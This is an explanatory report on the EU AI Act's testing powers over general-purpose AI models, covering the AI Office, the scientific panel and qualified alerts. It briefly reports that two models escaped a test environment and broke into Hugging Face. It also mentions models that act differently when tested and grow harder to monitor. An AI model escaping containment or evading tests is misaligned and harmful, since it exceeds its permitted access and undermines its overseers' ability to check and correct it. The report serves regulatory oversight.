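# Government powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models: access, independent experts and scientific-panel alerts

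## What is tested, by whom and under which rules

General-purpose AI models are the large, adaptable models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has given the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, the power to test these models whether or not their developers agree. The Commission can also demand documents from a developer, require changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market, and impose fines. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt it to act by sending a formal warning called a qualified alert. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranked these powers "among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed over frontier AI" (the most advanced models).

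### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

A model is a trained program consisting of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system, such as a chatbot, adds an interface, standing instructions and filters to a model. The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and the testing powers described here concern models.

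The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market.

Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines use training compute, the amount of arithmetic done to train a model, as a stand-in. Compute is counted in floating-point operations, which are single calculations, such as multiplications, on numbers that can have a fractional part. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 of these operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large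 dataset typically takes about that much compute. The figure is only indicative, so a model above it may be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

The law places its duties on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based anywhere in the world and can give the model away for free. It may offer the model as a download, build it into an app, or sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. The Commission interprets placing on the market to include internal use that is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that adapts someone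 else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

### When a model counts as posing systemic risk

Heavier duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm in the EU stemming from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

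Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model can enter this class in two ways. It can have "high impact capabilities", defined in the Act as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Or the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, because its capabilities or impact are equivalent by the criteria in an annex to the Act. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

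That is a one followed by 25 zeros, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. A processor performing a million billion operations per second would need about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand of them running continuously in parallel would need about twelve days.

Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as the most advanced models improve. Article 51 therefore obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below it. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, worked on the classification problem with a pool of international experts from September 2024 to June 2025. JRC (2025) lists six reports from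 this work, including one on compute thresholds. The version of the Act in force since late July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

The system relies first on providers to report their own models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. A provider that knows during training that its model will meet the condition therefore cannot wait until training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it discovers that the provider failed to notify it.

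The classification also affects when the Commission may test. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation, the Act's word for testing by or for the Commission. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information already gathered under its formal powers is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk. This second ground has no such condition, so the AI Office may evaluate the model without first using those powers to gather information.

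### What testing involves, and why a government would do its own

The simplest way to test a model is to give it tasks and score the results. To test for cyber offence capabilities, a tester might have the model try to break into a simulated company network. To test for biological weapons risks, a tester might give it laboratory problems and have specialists grade the answers. In adversarial testing, the tester tries to get past the model's safeguards, for example by disguising a request it would normally refuse.

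An API is enough for much of this testing. A tester who also has the weights can do more, such as retraining the model to see what it does without its refusals, or examining its internal state while it runs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations and fining proceedings and is called the Evaluation Regulation here, provides for both. Under it, access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach.

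A developer's employees can access the training data, internal test results, versions of the model without safeguards and incident logs, while someone with an ordinary account sees only the released product's answers. Researchers and governments that wanted more access usually had to ask the developer, which could set the terms or refuse. The developer also had a stake in what they found, since a bad result can delay a product.

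Similarly, until August 2026 the AI Office could engage informally with providers, as Christoph puts it, but could not compel them. According to the Office's own account in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), it spent a year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues", in which it pressed providers to improve how they assess and reduce risks.

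An incident in July 2026 made this dependence a political issue. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had on their own escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The complaint supports prompt reporting more than government testing, because an evaluation covers a chosen model over a chosen period and could easily have missed the event. But it also shows how much a regulator can miss when the developer decides what to disclose.

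### Who does what

Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, over which it has "exclusive competence" in the words of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. In practice the AI Office does the work, but it has no separate legal existence, and the Act treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, advises the Office on model testing as Lead Scientific Adviser.

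The AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which representatives of the member states sit, before evaluating a model. The Act requires only consultation, so an objection from the Board would not block the evaluation.

The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026 to support the AI Office and national authorities. The panel cannot order a provider to do anything, but it can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model. The Commission then decides whether to follow up the alert with a test. It may also pick individual panel members to carry out an evaluation on its behalf.

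Providers must cooperate with these measures, and those outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. Companies that build products on somebody else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, can report suspected breaches through a separate channel, and the AI Office also runs a secure tool for whistleblowers. National authorities supervise most AI systems and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), but neither can order the evaluation of a general-purpose model.

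### The duties behind the tests

An evaluation for compliance needs duties to check against. For all providers, these stand in the European Commission's *Article 53* text:

- keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how the provider trained and tested it, and supply it to the AI Office on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do;
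- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties in the first two items if the weights and other technical details are public. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps them secret.

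The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the further duties of providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must also report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The law thus makes the developer the first to test its model, and the Commission's evaluation checks that work or replaces it where it is missing.

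These articles are short, and phrases such as "state of the art" leave much open to interpretation. The 2025 Code of Practice gives more detail in three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright address all providers, while the one on safety and security is, according to the European Commission, relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed; Meta is the most prominent company that did not. According to the Commission, the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to help them apply the Code consistently.

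A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. This is weaker than following a European harmonised standard, which would give the provider a legal presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that subject. Providers that don't sign the Code have the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. According to Christoph, who cites the Commission's guidelines, they can also expect more requests for information.

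### When the rules took effect

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the scientific panel |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission adopts the Evaluation Regulation |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over providers begin |
| 10 August 2026 | The Evaluation Regulation enters into force |
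| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For a year, then, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. This gap was deliberate. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists August 2025 as the start date for the chapter on general-purpose models, but expressly excepts the article on fines. During that year the AI Office treated signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment in the Code as acting in good faith. The amendments of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the August 2026 date, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, so two similar models from one company can be under different obligations today.

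The Evaluation Regulation, which contains the detailed rules, took effect on 10 August, eight days after the power to evaluate, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The gap seems to have had no practical effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. These were requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

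### The course of a case

A case may start with a qualified alert, a complaint, a whistleblower's report, an incident or a suspicion that the AI Office forms from reading a provider's documents. The AI Office will usually talk to the provider first, in technical compliance dialogues that it calls the "first tool of choice". It can then send a formal request for information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the concern is systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. For the evaluation, the Commission adopts an access decision that sets out how and by when the provider must open its model. The Commission's staff or experts it appoints then do the testing. If they find a breach or a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose a fine of up to 3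 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A case need not pass through every stage. If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it before any testing takes place, and in an urgent case the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens fining proceedings.

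## The scientific panel: members, independence and access to information

Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the scientific panel sends qualified alerts, helps develop methods for testing models, and advises on which models pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), called the Panel Regulation here, sets the rules for choosing the members and for their work. These rules leave the panel free to decide what to warn about, but the Commission controls much of what the members need to prepare a warning, including access to company documents.

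### How the Commission chose the members

The Panel Regulation requires a public call for applicants and caps the panel at 60 members. The Commission sets the number for each term after consulting the AI Board, and it chose the maximum for the first term. Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and hundreds of people applied. The Commission appointed the members in June 2026, more than eight months after the deadline and two months before its powers over providers began.

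Applicants to the scientific panel needed a doctorate or equivalent experience. They also had to show expertise in at least one of the eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), including model evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of training compute. Members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. Suitable applicants who were not appointed go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members during the term.

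The panel should include one to three nationals of each EU country and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. The minimum of one applies only if a suitable person from that country applied and the panel still covers the necessary fields. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 out of 60, must be nationals of these 30 countries. The Commission must prefer the candidate from the underrepresented gender when two candidates are equally qualified.

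The European Commission's list of members, last updated on 5 November 2026, includes 49 EU and EEA nationals, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one, and seven of them (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have three. Liechtenstein has none. The other eleven members are nationals of Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most members work at universities.

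Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament and took part in the negotiations on the AI Act, criticised the quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission chose the members. Zenner says that national governments, whose approval the Panel Regulation needed, pressed the Commission to include the quotas. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to use the exception for countries without a suitable candidate. Only Liechtenstein has no member on the panel, so the Commission used the exception for at most one country. Still, the minimum of one member per country determines the nationality of at most 30 members. The four-fifths rule probably restricted the choice more, since the Commission could have appointed only one more person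 from outside the EEA.

### How the panel works

The Commission appoints a chair and a vice-chair from among the members, on the panel's recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Two other panel members belong to the centre and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge.

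The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the scientific panel's secretariat, which organises the panel's work and checks for conflicts of interest. The panel votes on its rules of procedure, but only the secretariat can propose them, and it must also agree to the result.

For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It must first consult the chair and consider expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns. Members can also start work without a request from the Commission, including on a qualified alert. However, the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are therefore unpaid, apart from travel expenses, and most of them have another job.

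The panel can gather evidence at hearings with companies, researchers and other outsiders. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The secretariat must publish who took part and what was concluded. The Panel Regulation doesn't oblige anyone to attend.

National market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems already on sale, can also ask for the panel's help, but must explain why they need it. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, weighing the panel's capacity against the need to give every country access to experts. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. The same 60 people handle both these requests and the work on general-purpose models.

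The support that a proposal needs within a full panel of 60, and the part the Commission plays, vary with the step:

| Step | Support needed in the panel | Role of the Commission, including the AI Office and secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a hearing | 3 members and the chair | The secretariat organises it |
| Ask for a provider's documents | 20 members | The AI Office can refuse |
| Recommend a chair | 31 members | The Commission appoints |
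| Adopt rules of procedure | 31 members | The secretariat proposes and must agree |
| Send a qualified alert | 31 members | None until the alert arrives |

### The independence rule

Article 10 of the Panel Regulation bars members from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contract with one, during their term. The ban covers only relationships "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

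The Commission's call for applicants left out this qualification and applied the ban from the date of application. Read literally, the call would exclude anyone with a paid chatbot subscription, since that is a contract with a provider. The Panel Regulation's version is binding and more sensible, but it leaves the Commission to decide which contracts matter and gives no examples.

The ban doesn't cover past ties, so someone who left an AI company shortly before applying could join the panel. Members must, however, list any jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, research support and public positions from the previous five years in their declarations of interests. They must also list current shareholdings above a certain size, patents and the interests of their spouses, parents and children, and update their declarations when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations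 on its website but takes steps to keep them out of search engine results.

Under the guidance attached to the call, Commission officials decide whether a declared interest is a conflict of interest. If it is, they can reject the applicant or appoint the person with restrictions, such as a ban on drafting or voting on a particular opinion. A qualified alert needs the support of a majority of all members, so a member who may not vote on it counts in practice as a vote against. If ten of the 60 members had to stand aside, an alert would still need 31 votes from the other 50.

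The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, had asked the Commission for a stricter approach that would keep conflicts of interest off the panel altogether. In its letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that the Commission could not manage conflicts in such a field. It also warned that if the panel is not objectively impartial, providers will get decisions overturned, as happened in March 2024 in a case about a medicine, *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*. ICCL expected no shortage of candidates, because the Commission and the member states already fund leading academics.

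Zenner took nearly the opposite view. The best people in the field often have some connection with industry, such as a research grant or a contract for adversarial testing. Zenner considered these ties acceptable if enough members had none and the panel as a whole was impartial. Zenner also wanted the panel to include people who had tested advanced models as outsiders, and such people are especially likely to have dealt with the companies that develop them.

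The AI Act is closer to Zenner's position, since Article 68 requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest". Impartiality as a group is a reasonable safeguard when all 60 members vote, but it protects less when one rapporteur and two contributors do the preparatory work and are the only members who see a company's documents. A conflict of interest could therefore do the most harm in the choice of those three people.

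### Members whose employers deal with AI companies

The panel includes several people from organisations that test or audit AI companies' models. According to METR's *Hjalmar Wijk* page, for example, Wijk is chief scientist at METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do and whether they could cause a catastrophe. METR is funded by donations. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units they use to measure usage. METR also provides technical assistance to the AI Office.

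METR works with the companies under formal agreements. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on negotiating them for a pilot in which METR assessed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Under Article 10, however, the test is whether the member has a contract with a provider. An agreement between METR and OpenAI binds METR, so on a literal reading it doesn't disqualify Wijk. The declaration form goes further than the ban because it covers support to the applicant's research organisation, including non-financial support, which would cover access and tokens.

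Besides financial ties, a conflict can arise when a panel member's organisation has already evaluated a model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. If the panel considered an alert about GPT-5.6 Sol, Wijk would have to judge a model on which METR had already published its findings. That would be a good reason to keep Wijk from drafting the alert, but the drafters would then lose someone whose organisation knows the model unusually well.

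Miles Brundage, another member, is at AVERI, an organisation that audits AI companies. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits are less of a temptation than cash because they can't pay salaries, but an auditor that relies on them would still be worse off if a company stopped providing them.

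Panel members can also have ties to a provider's critics. *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), announced that one of CAIS's researchers had joined the panel. In November 2026, CAIS organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's lawyers would probably raise this connection if the panel sent an alert about one of the company's models, though it doesn't show that Mazeika is biased. The declaration form covers such cases only in part, because it asks about opinions the applicant has defended, which may not include an employer's campaign.

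### Alessandro Abate's two roles

Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, was still on the Commission's list of panel members in November 2026. The adviser's post covers both model testing and the Office's work on AI innovation, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel expected the post's holder to have a strong say in the Office's hiring and operational decisions.

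Article 10 doesn't forbid a panel member from also advising the AI Office, because the AI Office is not a provider. The rule guards against influence from industry, while Abate's case raises the question of independence from the regulator. Article 68, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires that members "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in their panel work. The AI Office receives the panel's alerts and decides on its requests for documents. A person with both roles could vote for an alert and then advise the AI Office on how to respond, or help prepare a request for documents and then advise on whether to grant it.

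The Panel Regulation has a rule for a similar overlap. When the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether this could compromise the member's current work for the panel. If so, it must give that work to another member. (People hired for evaluations also face a separate independence test.) No equivalent rule covers a member who takes up a post at the AI Office, so the Commission must rely on its general tools, which are an updated declaration and, if officials see a conflict, restrictions on what the member may do. The Commission's list shows no restriction next to Abate's name. Although one vote in 60 will seldom decide anything, the panel is meant to give the AI Office an outside opinion, and it would serve that purpose better if its members did not also advise the Office from within.

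### How the panel gets a company's documents

Since the panel has no power over providers, it has to ask the Commission to send a request for information on its behalf. Articles 15 to 17 of the Panel Regulation set out the procedure:

1. At least one third of the members, 20 out of 60, authorise the rapporteur for a task to make the request.
2. The rapporteur sends it to the AI Office, naming the contributors and the purpose. The request must show that the rapporteur can't carry out the task without the information, and that it asks for no more than the task requires.
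3. The AI Office assesses whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking into account the provider's trade secrets. It has two weeks from receiving a complete request, and if it asks for more details, the request counts as incomplete until they arrive.
4. If the AI Office refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then asks the provider.
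5. Before seeing the answer, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how the information will stay confidential. The AI Office can still withhold the material if it foresees a security risk.
6. Only the rapporteur and the contributors get access, through a secure channel and for a limited time.

There are good reasons for these limits. The documents could include details of how a company trains its models or what its safeguards fail to stop, and every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. But the limits also mean that most members must rely on three colleagues, the rapporteur and two contributors. Even if all three support an alert, it needs votes from at least 28 other members who have not seen the documents.

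The AI Office has considerable discretion over the panel's requests. Even after it finds a request necessary and proportionate, under the Regulation it "may" prepare the decision but does not have to. The panel has no right to appeal a refusal. The AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the requests and its decisions, so the member states would at least learn of a pattern of refusals.

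Only a rapporteur can make the request, and the panel doesn't appoint its own rapporteurs. Article 7 gives that power to the Commission, while Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat. The difference matters little in practice, since the secretariat is part of the Commission. Members who start work on an alert by themselves have no right to a rapporteur, and without one they can't make the request. They would have to build their case from published research, hearings and any other sources they can find.

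A successful request for information yields only documents and answers. A panel member can test a model with the access that the Commission can compel only if the Commission appoints them to carry out an evaluation.

### The panel's meetings so far

The panel held its early meetings online. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. According to the Commission, they discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

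The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, after that meeting, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about such incidents. This let members influence what the companies had to answer more quickly than the six-step procedure would have, because the AI Office was sending the requests anyway. Contributing questions doesn't by itself entitle any panel member to read the replies.

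On 16 November the chair and vice-chair joined a meeting of the Advisory Forum, a separate body with members from industry, civil society and academia (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, in Brussels and online, where members met in person for the first time. In the morning the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and invited members to suggest topics for future work. In the afternoon members discussed the scope of the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Almost six months into its two-year term, the panel had helped with one set of requests and was still deciding what most of its own work would cover.

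## Qualified alerts and the AI Office's response

A qualified alert is the strongest step the scientific panel can take without the Commission's agreement. The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it. It does not have to investigate, and it can investigate a model without an alert.

### What the panel can warn about

The European Commission's *Article 90* text allows the panel to issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, for example because its training exceeded the compute threshold.

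Suspicion is a low standard of proof, so the panel doesn't have to show that anyone has suffered harm or that the provider has broken a rule. The words "concrete identifiable" are more restrictive, because the panel must point to a particular model and describe the risk it creates on an EU scale. In autumn 2026, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A general trend like this is better suited to a question to companies than to an alert, unless the panel can tie it to one model.

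An alert about a concrete risk leads mainly to an investigation, in which the Commission may demand documents, test the model and require changes. If the model is not yet classified as a systemic-risk model, the Commission can also designate it as one under Article 52, using criteria in an annex to the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users.

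An alert about classification concerns whether the model belongs in that class. For example, if a provider trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and never told the Commission, the panel could send the Commission its own estimate of the compute. The Commission could then demand the real figure from the provider and designate the model.

After designation, the provider has the heavier duties. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, a provider that disagrees with its designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give detailed new reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

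Article 52 mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk but not after an alert about classification, where it would seem to fit better. The version in force since July 2026 still has this mismatch. The mismatch should matter little in practice, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, using what it learned from any alert.

### How the panel adopts an alert

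Panel members may start preparing an alert at any time without permission. To send it, they need a simple majority of the whole panel (31 votes), however many members take part. In the recitals of the Panel Regulation, the European Commission justifies this requirement by citing the "possible implications of a qualified alert for a provider".

The panel can add more detailed steps in its rules of procedure. The rules must also cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. The Panel Regulation leaves open whether silence can count towards the 31 votes. If it can, members who don't answer would help an alert instead of hindering it. The Commission has an indirect say in whether silence counts, since the secretariat must agree to the rules of procedure.

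An alert must give reasons and contain at least:

- the provider's point of contact;
- a description of the facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

The panel doesn't have to include test results in an alert, hear from the provider first or propose a remedy. This keeps alerts quick to write, but an alert without test results would give the AI Office little to check.

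The alert then goes to the AI Office through a secure interface, which must also let the panel correct, modify or withdraw it. Early test results are often wrong, and a second laboratory may fail to reproduce a finding. The provider may also have fixed the problem in the meantime. The Panel Regulation doesn't specify whether a withdrawal needs a new majority. The rules of procedure could and probably should settle this, because the majority requirement would lose much of its purpose if one or two people could withdraw an alert.

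### The AI Office's options

Under Article 19 of the Panel Regulation, the AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. These measures range from a request for information to the withdrawal of a model from the market. If it launches none, the AI Office must close the alert.

The AI Office has to "process" the alert within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. The Office therefore has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it, and any investigation comes afterwards. It could meet the deadline by sending a letter with a few questions.

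The AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete, and the two-week deadline doesn't start, until the answer arrives. This is reasonable, because two weeks is a short time to check a claim about, for example, a model's skill at planning laboratory work, and the AI Office shouldn't have to reject a serious alert because test logs are missing. But the Panel Regulation doesn't limit how often the AI Office may ask or how much it may ask for, so the AI Office can postpone its own deadline.

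Before launching a measure, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, which gives the member states notice but no veto. Once the AI Office has decided to act, the secretariat consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measure. Appointing a rapporteur is compulsory here, whereas the Commission can choose whether to do so for most of the panel's work. The appointment keeps the panel involved in the case, and the rapporteur can also ask for a provider's documents if a third of the members agree. The panel's best chance of seeing internal evidence may therefore come only after it has sent the alert.

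Article 19's list of measures does not include designation. Read literally, the rule would require the AI Office to close an alert within two weeks if the Commission wanted to designate the model straight away and needed no further information. Closing the alert wouldn't prevent the designation, but the panel would then have no guaranteed rapporteur to advise on it.

Article 90 leaves the decision to investigate to the Commission, which "may" use its powers after an alert. The AI Office could find an alert convincing and still close it, for instance to spend its staff's time on another model. But the panel can insist on a decision after an alert, whereas without one the AI Office can leave a member's concern unanswered indefinitely.

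### An invented example

Suppose a company has released a model that it trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, somewhat below the threshold for systemic risk. A panel member at a university tests the model and finds that it can break into a simulated hospital network without human help.

| Day | Event | Votes or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The member starts drafting an alert | No vote needed |
| 10 | Four members ask for a hearing with hospital security staff, and the chair agrees | At least 3 members must ask |
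| 30 | First vote: 29 for, 9 against, 22 not voting | Fails, as it needs 31 |
| 41 | Second vote, after another laboratory reproduces the result: 35 for, 8 against, 17 not voting | Passes |
| 42 | The panel sends the alert | The AI Office has until day 56 |
| 50 | The AI Office asks for the full test logs | The alert becomes incomplete |
| 55 | The panel supplies the logs | The AI Office now has until day 69 |
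| 67 | The AI Office informs the AI Board and decides to request information from the company | Within the deadline |

The first vote fails, although 76 per cent of those voting support the alert. The AI Office takes 25 days to decide but still meets its two-week deadline, because the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete on day 55.

On day 67 the investigation has only begun. The company still has to answer, and the model is not yet classified as posing systemic risk. If the answers were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the model for compliance with the Act. To evaluate it for systemic risk, the Commission would first have to designate it as a systemic-risk model. The Commission would have to use the annex criteria because the model's training compute is below the threshold.

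If the AI Office had closed the alert instead, the panel could have gathered more evidence and voted on a new one. The Panel Regulation sets no waiting period and no limit on the number of alerts about one model.

### Whether a majority is too high a bar

The Commission's draft of the Panel Regulation would have required a "qualified majority" for an alert, which is more than a simple majority. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called this bar unnecessarily high, since an alert doesn't automatically lead to designation, and warned that the panel could become deadlocked and miss evidence of a serious risk. The Commission changed the requirement to a simple majority in the final version.

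The threshold for an alert is harder to reach than it sounds, because abstentions count against it. If 45 members vote, 69 per cent of them must support the alert, and if 40 vote, 78 per cent must. The members cover fields as different as biology, computer security and law, so only a minority can judge a technical finding in any one field at first hand. The others have to trust their colleagues or abstain.

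The legislators may have intended a lower threshold. Article 68 of the Act requires the Commission to make rules for "the scientific panel and its members to issue alerts", which could mean that members may also send alerts individually or in small groups. However, Article 90 gives the power to the panel and doesn't mention its members. The Commission's reading is therefore reasonable, though the Act would also have allowed a lower threshold.

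Requiring a majority prevents a few members with a grievance against a company, or a strong view on a disputed theory, from speaking for the whole panel. An alert backed by 31 members is also harder for the AI Office to dismiss than one backed by five. If alerts were easy to send, the AI Office might receive more than it could properly assess in two weeks each.

How many panel members should have to support an alert depends largely on whether alerts become public. A mistaken public alert could drive away a company's customers before anyone had checked the facts, which is a good reason to require broad support. A mistaken confidential alert uses some of the AI Office's staff time and perhaps does the provider no harm, but if the panel fails to send an alert, a dangerous model could stay on the market. The present rules require fairly broad support and do not require publication, and both of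 these protect providers. For confidential alerts, requiring the support of a third of the members would probably be enough to prevent small factions from sending them.

Members who fall short of a majority can still contact the AI Office informally, but an informal warning doesn't trigger a deadline or the appointment of a rapporteur.

### What the panel can know

Panel members can detect some dangers from outside a company. They can test a released model through an ordinary account, and more thoroughly if its weights are public. If a model helps novices carry out cyberattacks, such tests could easily give the panel reason to suspect a concrete risk.

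It is much harder to learn what happens inside a company. Months before its public release, a model might try to escape its test environment or behave differently when it detects a test. Outsiders usually hear of this only if the company discloses it or an employee reports it. A panel member whose organisation tests unreleased models might know more, but a confidentiality agreement with the company could stop them from telling the panel.

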